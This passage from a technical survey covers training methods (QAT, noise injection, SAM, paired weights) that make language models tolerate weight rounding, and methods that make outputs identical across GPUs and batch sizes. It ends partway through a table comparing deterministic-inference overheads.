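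These methods take much less compute than training a low-bit model from scratch, but some comparisons exaggerate the difference. Okoshi and colleagues compared their 2-bit Qwen3-1.7B, which needed 968 million tokens of QAT, with BitNet b1.58 2B4T, which has three-valued weights and was trained from scratch on 4 trillion tokens. The Qwen3 model scored higher on MATH-500 (48.6% against 43.4%) and slightly lower on GSM8K, a test of simpler mathematics problems. The 968 million tokens don't include the full-precision training that Qwen3 had already received.

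### Released models

Moonshot AI applied QAT to Kimi K2 Thinking during post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on general text into an assistant. Moonshot reports the model's benchmark scores with the INT4 experts in place, so the scores apply to the version people download. But without scores for a full-precision version, readers can't use them to tell how much the rounding reduced accuracy.

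DeepSeek uses FP4 for the experts in its V4 models and for the indexer, which selects the earlier tokens that attention uses. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), even the first few layers now consist of experts, whereas in V3 they were ordinary feed-forward layers. FP4 therefore covers more of the network than it would have if used for the experts in V3. Both companies' models are mixtures of experts, which the scaling-law experiments did not include.

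At NVIDIA, Xin and colleagues compared NVFP4 versions of several Nemotron models with the full-precision BF16 originals and found similar scores across a wide range of tasks. They released the quantized models and the training code. Esser and colleagues also compared models quantized with SiLQ with the 16-bit originals, and they claim nearly lossless quality. No benchmark average fell by more than two points, but they ran each experiment only once, so they can't say how much of a small difference is due to chance.

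## Can noise or a sharpness penalty in the loss make a model tolerate rounding?

QAT prepares a model for one quantizer, which the developer has to choose before training ends. The developer of an open-weight model often can't choose one, because the people who download the model will choose their own formats. Instead, the developer can change the training loss so that the model tolerates small changes to its numbers in general, either by adding random noise during training or by penalising *sharpness* (high curvature). Both methods try to flatten the loss surface, unlike margin penalties, which widen the logit gap directly.

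### Noise as a curvature penalty

Suppose the training software adds a small random number $\epsilon_i$ to each weight before every forward pass. It draws these numbers independently from a bell curve with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The Taylor expansion of the loss is then

$$L(w+\epsilon) \approx L(w) + \sum_i g_i \epsilon_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\epsilon_i \epsilon_j$$

Over many training steps, the optimizer minimises the average of this expression. Each $\epsilon_i$ averages zero, so the gradient term disappears. As with independent rounding errors, only the diagonal of the curvature matrix remains, and each $\epsilon_i^2$ averages $\sigma^2$:

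$$\mathbb{E}[L(w+\epsilon)] \approx L(w) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

Training with noise therefore penalises the trace of $H$ without computing $H$, which for a billion weights would have a billion billion entries. The software computes the gradient at the noisy weights and uses it to update the clean ones. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes this procedure to make a model resistant to random changes in its weights.

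Evenly spread rounding errors have variance $s^2/12$, where $s$ is the rounding step. Training with noise of the same variance adds a penalty of $s^2/24 \times \mathrm{tr}(H)$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss. This penalty equals the second-order estimate of the expected increase in loss from rounding. For a step of 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0029. The model learns to tolerate errors of that size wherever the grid values lie.

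The noise must average to zero. Otherwise the gradient term remains, and training lowers the loss around a point slightly away from the weights the developer will keep. *Efficiently Training A Flat Neural Network Before It has been Quantizated* (2025) warns that a biased form of noise injection makes training unstable and leads to a worse solution. It proposes an unbiased form whose strength grows during training.

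A fixed noise level can also reward a change that doesn't help with quantization. If a normalization layer rescales a layer's output, doubling all of that layer's weights doesn't change the model's predictions, but it cuts the loss's curvature with respect to those weights to a quarter, so the noise does less harm. The quantizer's step size doubles along with the largest weight, so rounding does as much harm as before. The noise should therefore scale with the weights or with the step size.

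A low trace does not always mean a flat loss surface. The trace adds up positive and negative curvatures, so training can lower it by finding directions in which the loss curves downwards. *WinQ* (2026) reports stronger negative curvature when a one-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with 2-bit weights and added noise than when it was trained without noise. *WinQ* adds the noise to speed up QAT.

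The link between noise and penalties on the loss goes back at least to a 1995 paper by Christopher Bishop, and several groups applied related ideas to quantization in 2020. Quant-Noise rounded a random subset of the weights in each forward pass, so that the other weights received exact gradients. Chmiel and colleagues penalised kurtosis to spread each layer's weights more evenly across their range. A third method penalised the sum of the absolute gradients, $\sum_i |g_i|$, because, to first order, rounding errors no larger than $s/2$ can raise the loss by at most $(s/2)\sum_i |g_i|$.

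### Noise on attention scores

Noise can also go into a model's activations. Pandey, Chavan and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models*, add it to attention scores. Softmax turns a head's scores $z_i$ for the earlier tokens into attention weights $a_i$. If score $j$ is slightly wrong, attention weight $i$ changes in proportion to

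$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial z_j} = a_i(\mathbf{1}_{i=j} - a_j)$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{i=j}$ is 1 if $i$ equals $j$ and 0 otherwise. The matrix of these values is the *Jacobian*. Its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures how sensitive the head is to errors in its scores:

$$\|J\|_F^2 = \sum_i a_i^2 - 2\sum_i a_i^3 + \Big(\sum_i a_i^2\Big)^2$$

A head that splits its attention equally between two tokens has a sensitivity of 0.5. If it gives one token 99% and the other 1%, the sensitivity is only 0.02, because a small change in the scores hardly affects such a one-sided split. Spreading attention evenly over 100 tokens gives a sensitivity of about 0.1.

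Pandey and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise to half the sensitivity, which would be 0.25 for the evenly split head and 0.01 for the one-sided one. In practice, the software averages the squared sensitivity over heads and texts for each position, and updates this average every 100 training steps. This noise penalises the curvature of the loss with respect to the scores, by the same derivation as above. Pandey and colleagues argue that lower curvature also limits the size of the Jacobian, but their proof drops one term of the curvature and assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction. They did observe the Jacobian shrinking during training, and attention became more diffuse.

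The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 37% from a test on SigLIP, an image-recognition model. With 4-bit weights and activations and RepQViT, a PTQ method for image models, noise training raised SigLIP's accuracy by 37 percentage points, from 32.5% to 69.8%. With ERQ, another such method, accuracy rose from 51.2% to 60.1%. At 8 bits, the gains were below one point. Noise also added only about one point to QAT, raising accuracy from 30.3% to 31.4%. That QAT baseline was probably weak, since both QAT scores are far below those from PTQ with ERQ.

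For language models, the results depend on the PTQ method. Pandey and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B with and without noise, then quantized them. With AWQ, a method that rescales channels to protect the most important weights, noise lowered Qwen's W4A4 perplexity from 8,121 to 3,281, but both models are unusable. With GPTQ at 6 bits, it lowered Qwen's perplexity from 28.4 to 21.5, a more useful gain. The rotation method SpinQuant gave by far the lowest perplexity at W4A4:

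| Model | Perplexity at the highest precision tested | Perplexity at W4A4 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, no noise | 7.97 | 10.72 | 2.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, noise | 8.12 | 11.18 | 3.06 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, no noise | 8.32 | 10.49 | 2.17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, noise | 8.11 | 10.33 | 2.22 |

With SpinQuant, noise made Llama's perplexity worse at all four precisions tested. Qwen's perplexity improved at all four, but by about the same amount each time, including at the highest precision, where rounding does little damage. The noise therefore seems to have made Qwen a slightly better model without making it more tolerant of rounding. At W4A4, average accuracy rose by 2.3 points for Qwen and fell by 0.1 for Llama. Adding noise to attention scores may not help much once rotations have dealt with the outliers.

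### Sharpness-aware minimization

Noise training lowers the average loss over random changes to the weights. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead tries to lower the loss under the worst change within a given distance, the radius $\rho$:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \; L(w+\epsilon)$$

Here $\|\epsilon\|$ is the length of the whole list of changes, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Finding the worst change exactly would take too long, so SAM approximates it with one gradient calculation and then uses a second to update the weights:

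1. It computes the gradient $g$ at the current weights. The loss rises fastest in this direction, so SAM temporarily moves the weights by $\epsilon = \rho\, g/\|g\|$.
2. It computes the gradient again at the moved weights, returns to the original weights and updates them with the second gradient.

Suppose a weight is 0.1 away from its best value in a valley with a curvature of 5, so the gradient is 0.5. With a radius of 0.05, SAM computes the gradient 0.15 away from the best value, where it is 0.75. In a wider valley with a curvature of 1, the gradient is 0.5 when the weight is 0.5 away, and the gradient SAM uses is 0.55. SAM thus increases the update by 50% in the steep valley and by 10% in the wide one. The larger updates make it harder for the weights to settle in steep valleys, so training tends to end in wider ones.

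The second gradient is approximately $g + \rho H g/\|g\|$, which is the gradient of $L + \rho\|g\|$, so SAM approximately penalises the length of the gradient. Each training batch has a slightly different gradient, even near a minimum of the average loss, so SAM perturbs the weights in many directions over many steps. Theory suggests that with a batch of one example, SAM reduces the trace of $H$, the same quantity that noise penalises. However, calculating two gradients roughly doubles the computation per training step.

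### Training language models with SAM

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested SAM on OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They took a checkpoint trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it for another 50 billion while lowering the learning rate, once with AdamW and once with SAM at a radius of 0.05. They then rounded both models to NF4, a 4-bit format whose values are spaced for weights that follow a bell curve.

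| Training | Average on ten benchmarks, BF16 | Average, 4 bits | GSM8K, BF16 | GSM8K, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 43.2 | 38.9 | 44.0 | 21.6 |
| SAM | 42.9 | 40.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |

The SAM model scored slightly lower than the AdamW model before quantization but higher after it. Watts and colleagues measured both models' drops from the AdamW model's pre-quantization score of 43.2, which slightly overstates the SAM model's drop. The AdamW model dropped 4.3 points and the SAM model 2.6, which is 40% less.

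Most of the difference comes from the mathematics test GSM8K. On the other nine benchmarks, the AdamW model loses an average of 2.3 points and the SAM model loses 1.9, only about 17% less. The GSM8K result may still matter, because multi-step reasoning is especially sensitive to rounding. But the comparison uses only one training run per optimizer, so a large change on a single benchmark is weak evidence for a general effect.

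Experiments on smaller models support the main result. Watts and colleagues trained models of 20 to 150 million parameters from scratch with AdamW and with SAM. For a 60-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens, 4-bit rounding raised the loss by 0.14 with AdamW and 0.08 with SAM. In longer runs, rounding did two to three times as much damage to the AdamW models as to the SAM models. Before rounding, the SAM models had similar or higher loss than the AdamW models, but the learning rates had been tuned for AdamW. Using SAM only for the last 10% of training, while the learning rate fell, kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the computation, compared with 100% when SAM was used throughout.

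SAM might look more robust only because it learns more slowly. Armstrong's results suggested that updates made after a model has stopped improving increase the damage from rounding, so a slower optimizer could have an advantage. Watts and colleagues checked this by comparing models with the same full-precision loss, and the SAM models still forgot less during later fine-tuning. They did not run this check for quantization.

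They also tested whether a higher learning rate could flatten the loss surface without SAM's extra computation. In plain gradient descent, each update multiplies a weight's distance from the bottom of a valley by $1 - \eta h$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the curvature. If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the distance grows with every step, so the weights can't settle there. For example, a learning rate of 0.001 rules out valleys with a curvature above 2,000, and a rate of 0.01 rules out those above 200. AdamW rescales its updates, so this limit doesn't apply to it exactly.

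The 60-million-parameter model had its lowest full-precision loss at a peak learning rate of 0.0003, but damage from 4-bit rounding kept falling as the rate rose to 0.003, the highest tested. Shortening the final decay phase from 20% to 10% of training also reduced the damage, although 20% gave the best full-precision loss. These results agree with Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' finding that quantization error rises when the learning rate falls. A developer who plans to release only a quantized model could therefore try a higher peak learning rate and a shorter decay before taking on the extra compute of SAM.

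### Adding SAM to Muon

*Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) combined SAM with the Muon optimizer. Ordinary SAM temporarily moves the weights along the gradient. The paper's method, SOMA, first transforms this move in the same way that Muon transforms its updates. SOMA also chooses the move using the previous step's gradient, so it needs only one new gradient per step and added only 3% to Muon's training time on the larger model. FP-SOMA, a version that computes both gradients anew, took 2.4 times as long as Muon.

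They continued training two released models, Pythia-70M and the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 small, for several hundred million tokens, then quantized the weights to 4 bits with AWQ. The table shows perplexity before and after quantization. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimizer than AdamW.

| Optimizer | Pythia-70M, before → after | Rise | GPT-2 small, before → after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
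| Muon | 33.60 → 37.28 | 10.96% | 22.96 → 23.87 | 3.98% |
| SOMA | 33.66 → 37.21 | 10.55% | 22.95 → 23.86 | 3.96% |
| FP-SOMA | 33.65 → 37.08 | 10.20% | 23.07 → 23.86 | 3.42% |
| AdamW | 34.03 → 37.81 | 11.12% | 23.12 → 23.94 | 3.55% |
| AdamW with SAM | 33.80 → 37.34 | 10.46% | 23.12 → 23.94 | 3.58% |
| SGD | 37.77 → 43.24 | 14.46% | 24.17 → 25.25 | 4.46% |
| SGD with SAM | 37.82 → 43.33 | 14.56% | 24.17 → 25.27 | 4.53% |

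The choice between SGD and the other optimizers mattered far more than adding SAM. On Pythia-70M, FP-SOMA reduced Muon's rise in perplexity by less than one percentage point. On GPT-2 small, FP-SOMA's rise was smaller because its model was worse before quantization, and the quantized models are almost identical. SAM appears to help AdamW on Pythia-70M, but the run with SAM also used a learning rate about 40% higher, which may explain some of the gain.

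These experiments may underestimate SAM. Geetika and colleagues chose each radius according to the model's full-precision performance. On Pythia-70M, they chose a radius of 0.0003 for both SOMA and FP-SOMA, the smallest value their search allowed, which reduced the penalty almost to nothing. The training runs were also short, which left little time to change the curvature of the already trained models.

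### Can such a small radius protect against rounding?

Even the larger radius used by Watts and colleagues is tiny compared with rounding error. If errors spread evenly across a step $s$, the combined error of $N$ weights has a length of about

$$\|d\| \approx s\sqrt{\frac{N}{12}}$$

For a billion weights and a step of 0.01, the rounding error has a length of about 91, which is about 1,800 times SAM's radius of 0.05. A step of 0.01 is realistic for a 4-bit model. Chen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the rounded and original weights of Qwen3-32B, and their result implies an error of about 9.5% of the weights' length. For weights with a typical size of 0.03, that is 0.0029 per weight, as expected from a step of 0.01.

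The comparison looks less extreme in any single direction. SAM moves the weights by the full 0.05 in one direction, whereas rounding spreads its error over a billion directions. A random rounding error typically moves the weights by only 0.0029 in any fixed direction, about one-seventeenth as far. Rounding does damage because many small contributions add up, which is why the trace matters. If SAM reduces the curvature in enough directions, the total damage also falls.

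SAM's small radius doesn't matter if the loss surface is shaped like a parabola, because the curvature is then the same at every distance and halving it near the trained weights also halves the damage from large errors. Watts and colleagues have some evidence that the benefit extends well beyond SAM's radius. They added random noise of up to 2.5% of the length of each layer's weight vector, and models trained with SAM degraded less. For a 60-million-parameter model with weights of about 0.03, noise of that size would have a length of about 6, more than 100 times the radius. That is still only about a quarter of the relative error that 4-bit rounding causes.

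The loss surface may not keep this shape over longer distances. Suppose the loss along some direction also contains a term that grows with the fourth power of the distance, and that at SAM's radius this term is a millionth of the quadratic one. SAM would not detect it there, but at 1,800 times the distance it would be about three times as large as the quadratic term. Watts and colleagues note that reducing curvature gives no theoretical guarantee outside the region where the quadratic approximation holds. They tested the approximation for fine-tuning and found that it usually overestimated the damage, which is reassuring, but rounding moves the weights in different directions than fine-tuning does.

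Protsenko, Kharkevich and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Quantization by Learning Low-Loss Subspaces*, deal with the distance problem directly. They train two copies of every weight and, for each batch, use a random value between the two. A penalty pushes the copies at least one quantization step apart. If $d_i$ is the distance between the two copies of weight $i$, the penalty is the average over all weights of

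$$\max(0,\ 1 - d_i/s)^2$$

After training, they round the midpoint of each pair. Rounding moves a number by at most half a step, so the result stays between the two copies. For example, with copies at 0.21 and 0.41 and a step of 0.2, the midpoint of 0.31 rounds to 0.4. This amounts to training with noise as large as the rounding error. If the copies are exactly one step apart, the random values around the midpoint have a variance of $s^2/12$, and the noise penalty again equals the expected damage from rounding.

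On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, simple 4-bit rounding reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 network from 76.8% to 0.1%. The accuracy of the network trained with paired weights fell only from 76.4% to 75.9%. LSQ, the QAT method with learned step sizes, reached 76.1%. At 5 and 6 bits, the paired method did slightly better than LSQ. Paired-weight networks trained for one bit width also improved when run with more bits, whereas LSQ networks stayed the same or got worse. This would help a developer who doesn't know which format users will choose.

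The method never rounds during training, but it still requires a target step size, and it doubles the number of weights to train. It covers only weight rounding, so Protsenko and colleagues used LSQ to quantize activations to 4 bits. They tested the method only on image networks, where it worked best when the network was large relative to its dataset. They expect large language models to be good candidates because their loss surfaces are flat in many directions, but they have not tested this.

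## Can a model be trained to give the same output on different GPUs and batch sizes?

Noise training and sharpness penalties are meant to keep a model's average loss low when its numbers change slightly. Identical output is a stricter goal, because a single different token can change the rest of an answer even when the loss barely changes. Fine-tuning can make such differences rarer, but so far only controlling the arithmetic has made whole answers identical.

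### How much outputs vary

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They used greedy decoding, so differences in output could only come from the arithmetic. The table shows their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, in three number formats.

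| Measure | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy on AIME 2024 (points) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy on MATH-500 (points) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| MATH-500 problems with more than one answer text | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| Average position of the first different token, MATH-500 | 65 | 395 | 1,826 |

A standard deviation of 9.15 points over 12 configurations means that the best and worst scores on AIME 2024 were at least 17 points apart. Much of this spread is due to the test's small size, since it has only 30 problems. Once the texts diverge, each configuration amounts to a new attempt, and if the model had an even chance of solving each problem, luck alone would give a standard deviation of 9.1 points. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, accuracy varied by only about one point, although almost every answer differed somewhere. Answer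 length varied more, with a standard deviation that averaged about 9,200 tokens for a given AIME problem. This makes it harder to compare methods of shortening a model's reasoning.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured variation in token probabilities instead of text. It tested four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910, at batch sizes from 2 to 16. The variation was similar for all the models and chips. It was largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller near 0 or 1. Softmax accounts for this pattern, because small errors in its inputs barely change outputs that are near 0 or 1. Attention weights are insensitive to small errors in their scores for the same reason when one token gets nearly all the weight. A model that usually gives one token a probability near 1 will therefore vary less than other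 models on the same hardware.

The effect of the arithmetic is harder to measure when a model samples its tokens at random. Yuan and colleagues ran the same reasoning model 16 times on AIME 2024 in each of six configurations, sampling at random. In BF16, the six average scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. They attribute most of this variation to numerical precision, but random sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points. With 64 runs per configuration, the averages varied more in FP32 (0.74 points) than in BF16 (0.37), which also suggests that most of the variation comes from sampling.

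### How a rounding difference becomes a different text

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with greedy decoding. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. The answers then gave Feynman's place of birth, which 992 continued as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each answer was 1,000 tokens long, and there were 80 different texts in total, the most common of which occurred only 78 times.

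Changing the batch size alters some low-order digits, and the later layers carry the difference through to the logits. Neighbouring BF16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a tiny difference before the final rounding can move a logit in that range by 0.125. The gap between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the tokens' probabilities, so "know" and "have" were also 0.125 apart in the first run of the example from Yuan and colleagues (ln(49.75/43.91) ≈ 0.125). In the second run the two tokens were tied, and "have" came first.

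Rounding differences apparently don't build up before they change a token. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared the KV cache of a request in a batch with the cache from a deterministic reference run. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the difference stayed level from token to token, then jumped at the first different token by a factor of 41 for keys and 44 for values. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' account, in which errors accumulate over a long answer. Long answers may diverge more often because they contain more near-ties.

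Cooper and colleagues estimated how often this should happen. In 2.6 million generation steps from three models, the share of steps with a logit gap below a small value $x$ was about $\rho x$, with $\rho$ between 0.06 and 0.17. If the arithmetic shifts the gap by $\Delta$, the token flips only when the shift is larger than the gap and in the direction that closes it. The chance of a flip at one step is therefore about

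$$p \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,|\Delta|$$

and an answer of $L$ tokens diverges with probability $1-(1-p)^L$. Between two GPU types, the median shift in BF16 was 0.063. With $\rho$ = 0.1, $p$ is about 0.3%, so 61% of 300-token answers and 99.8% of 2,000-token answers would diverge. The full version of this estimate was typically 1.5 times the measured rate. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different texts on at least two of the three GPU types tested, depending on the model and benchmark. Chu and colleagues measured flips caused by batching alone at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps in five models.

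The flip rate is proportional to the shift, so ten times more precision reduces the number of flips to about a tenth, but only exact agreement makes them impossible.

### A precision mismatch in production

Mixed precision can cause worse errors than a swap between two nearly equal tokens. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes one case. The company serves Claude on Google's TPUs as well as on NVIDIA and Amazon hardware, and in December 2024 its engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model computed next-token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converted some operations to FP32, the native format of the TPU's vector processor. As a result, operations that should have ranked the same token highest ranked different ones, and the most probable token disappeared from the list of candidates.

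The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 because they believed a rewrite of the sampling code had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the approximate search for the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results with certain batch sizes and model configurations. This second bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

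Anthropic says its evaluations did not detect the degradation users were reporting at the time, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The engineers reversed the change in September, switched to an exact search and standardised more operations on FP32. Training could not have prevented this failure, because a faulty search can return the wrong tokens even when the model gives the right one a very high probability.

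### A penalty on narrow logit gaps

Ordinary token flips need a narrow logit gap, and training can widen it. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, fine-tune models with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \max\big(0,\ m - (\ell^{(1)} - \ell^{(2)})\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual label loss, $\ell^{(1)}$ and $\ell^{(2)}$ are the model's two highest logits, $m$ is the target margin, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, which they set to 1. With a target of 0.75 and a gap of 0.5, the penalty is 0.25, and its gradient raises the first logit and lowers the second. The penalty is zero once the gap reaches 0.75, so it affects only steps where the gap is smaller than that.

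The penalty compares the model's top two tokens, regardless of which token is correct. Suppose a model gives three tokens logits of 5, 4 and 3, and the third is the label. A penalty on the gap between the label and its strongest competitor would push the 3 up towards the 5 and could leave the two nearly tied. The penalty on the top two pushes the 5 and the 4 apart. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried the label version first, and it reduced the median gap from 1.125 to 0.625. Their final version strengthens the model's first choice even when that choice is wrong, and only the label loss counteracts this.

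To set $m$, they measured numerical noise by running each text alone, then in a batch of 32, and recording how much the gap between the same two tokens changed. As a control, they ran each text alone a second time, which flipped no tokens. For Qwen2.5-0.5B in BF16, 99.9% of the changes were at most 0.375. This 99.9th percentile, $Q$, was exactly one eighth as large in FP16, as expected from its three extra fraction bits, and 0.00006 in FP32.

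The margin follows from a worst-case argument. If noise can lower the first logit by $Q$ and raise the second by $Q$, the first stays ahead only if

$$\ell^{(1)} - Q > \ell^{(2)} + Q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \ell^{(1)} - \ell^{(2)} > 2Q$$

so they set $m = 2Q$. This argument counts the noise twice, however. It would be right if $Q$ were the largest change in a single logit, but they measured the change in the gap, which already combines the movements of both logits. A gap of $Q$ would therefore be enough to survive 99.9% of the measured changes.

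The larger target may still be useful because the penalty only encourages a wide gap, and many steps fall short of the target. The table shows the results of varying the target for Qwen2.5-0.5B. A *fragile* step has a gap smaller than $Q$, and both effects are relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

| Target margin | Rise in perplexity | Fall in fragile steps | Fall divided by rise |
|---|---|---|---|
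| 0.1875 (Q/2) | 0.8% | 2.5% | 3.30 |
| 0.375 (Q) | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.85 |
| 0.75 (2Q) | 2.2% | 20.5% | 9.39 |
| 1.5 (4Q) | 7.5% | 38.6% | 5.15 |
| 3.0 (8Q) | 39.5% | 63.3% | 1.61 |

The target of $2Q$ gave the best return. Each target was double the previous one, so the true optimum could be anywhere between $Q$ and $4Q$.

The measured value of $Q$ also depends on matrix shapes. With 512-token texts, the instruction-tuned version of the same model showed no numerical changes at any of three batch sizes. With 384-token texts, it showed none in a batch of 32, but more than half of the steps changed in batches of 8 and 16. A developer who measured only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the model was batch-invariant.

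### What the penalty achieved

Ordinary fine-tuning is a strong baseline because training on text from the target domain makes a model more confident. In one test, it reduced flips by 22% without any penalty. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty therefore compared their method with fine-tuning on the same data. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K for 200 steps and counted *mismatched steps*, where the highest-ranked token differed between a request run alone and the same request in a batch of 32. For this model, $Q$ was 0.75, so their rule gave a target of 1.5.

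| Training | Mismatched steps | Largest gap at a mismatch | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 197 | 0.500 | 35.94% |
| Target margin 0.375 | 177 | 0.625 | 34.65% |
| Target margin 0.75 | 139 | 0.875 | 33.51% |
| Target margin 1.5 | 128 | 0.625 | 33.06% |

With the target of 1.5, mismatched steps fell by 35%. The share of 256 answers that diverged fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, with almost no change in average length. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points, or 38 fewer correct answers out of 1,319. Chance would not easily explain either difference (p = 0.004 for divergence and 0.023 for accuracy). Halving the target produced most of the reduction in mismatches but also most of the loss in accuracy.

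These answers were only about 120 tokens long. If flips are equally common throughout a text, an answer ten times as long would diverge 99.96% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 99.2% of the time with the penalty. For a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens, a 35% reduction in flips would hardly change the chance of getting the same text twice.

The penalty also didn't narrow the range of gaps at which flips occur. The median gap at a mismatch was 0.125 in all four models, and the largest was no smaller than with ordinary fine-tuning. The hardware noise was the same after training, and the model still had some narrow gaps because removing them all would reduce accuracy too much. The penalty mostly compressed the distribution of gaps, raising the 5th percentile from 0.375 to 0.5 and lowering the 95th from 13.9 to 12.0.

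The training helped only within its own domain. After training on GSM8K, the model's outputs on MBPP, a set of programming problems, diverged slightly more often than with ordinary fine-tuning. Some model families didn't benefit. Small targets made GPT-2-medium and DistilGPT-2 more fragile, and no target helped Pythia-410M. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty thought the ratio of $Q$ to the median gap could predict which models would benefit, and it did for the first six. But GPT-Neo-125M and DistilGPT-2 then had opposite results despite having the same ratio, 0.67.

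They trained only models with fewer than half a billion parameters, because their GPU did not have enough memory to fully fine-tune larger ones. They also trained only against noise from batching. Cooper and colleagues measured shifts of similar size between GPU types, so the penalty might also reduce flips between GPU types, but this is untested.

### Making the arithmetic agree

Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant kernels for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention. These kernels add the terms of each sum in the same order at every batch size. The matrix multiplication kernel uses one compiled configuration for all matrix shapes, which makes it about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library.

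Attention is harder to make batch-invariant. When a model generates one token after a long text, the kernel has to split the sum over earlier tokens into pieces, and standard kernels choose the number of pieces that keeps the GPU's cores busy. They might split 1,000 cached tokens into four pieces of 250 under one load and divide them differently under another. The batch-invariant kernel instead fixes the size of each piece, for example at 256 tokens, so it always splits those 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

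With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test, Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short answers, though Thinking Machines had not fully optimised the kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that the developers of SGLang, an open-source serving system, built on this work. Batch invariance does not always require slower software. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that Apple's graphics software gave bit-identical results in tests where NVIDIA's did not.

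Batch-invariant kernels do not produce the same output on different GPU generations, because the matrix circuits round differently. LayerCast, by Yuan and colleagues, reduces these differences by doing the arithmetic in FP32. It stores the weights in BF16 and converts each matrix to FP32 just before using it, so it needs 34% less memory than a model held entirely in FP32. In their tests, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. But LayerCast is slow because the conversion creates a temporary FP32 copy of each matrix, and the chip then has to read twice as many bytes as it would in BF16.

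LayerCast also leaves the order of addition to NVIDIA's library, which chooses different kernels on different GPUs. Cooper and colleagues tested seven matrix multiplications and found none for which LayerCast gave the same bits on an A100, an L40S and an H100. Their own system, ReproFuse, fixes the order with four rules:

1. It multiplies and adds only with the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, not its matrix circuits.
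2. It chooses the kernel configuration from the shape of the matrices alone, with no speed test on the local chip.
3. When it splits a long sum, the length of the sum determines the pieces, and it always combines the subtotals in the same order.
4. For batches of up to 64, neither the configuration nor the split depends on the batch size.

All seven multiplications then gave identical bits on the three GPUs. ReproFuse converts the weights inside the kernel, so the chip reads them in BF16, and complete benchmark runs were 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as with LayerCast. It is still slower than ordinary inference because it doesn't use the matrix circuits. When the same kernels used those circuits in a lower-precision mode, they ran 2.4 times as fast during token generation and 5.6 times as fast on long prompts.

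Cooper and colleagues then compared complete answers on the three GPUs, using three models and four benchmarks. LayerCast left differences in five of the twelve model-benchmark combinations, affecting up to 0.51% of problems. ReproFuse left a difference in only one combination, on a single problem out of more than a thousand. In that problem, two tokens were exactly tied on the H100 but about four millionths apart on the other GPUs. The researchers traced the difference to the H100's attention kernel, which ReproFuse doesn't cover because it handles only the matrix multiplications in a model's linear layers. Each test used a single GPU, so the results don't cover models spread over several.

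### Checking only the risky tokens

Another option is to keep the fast kernels and correct their errors. LLM-42 generates text normally, checks every token against a deterministic recomputation, and backtracks when the two differ. Most checks find no difference, because only about 1% of tokens or fewer change.

MarginGate, by Chu and colleagues, checks a token only when the logit gap is below a threshold. If the check gives a different token, MarginGate uses that token and replaces the keys and values for that position. Earlier entries in the cache can stay, because their errors don't grow before a token flips. For each model, the researchers chose the lowest threshold at which every answer in their MATH-500 tests matched the reference. The table gives the extra running time compared with plain BF16 on an NVIDIA A6000, with batches of eight.

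| Model | LayerCast | LLM-42 | MarginGate | Tokens MarginGate checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
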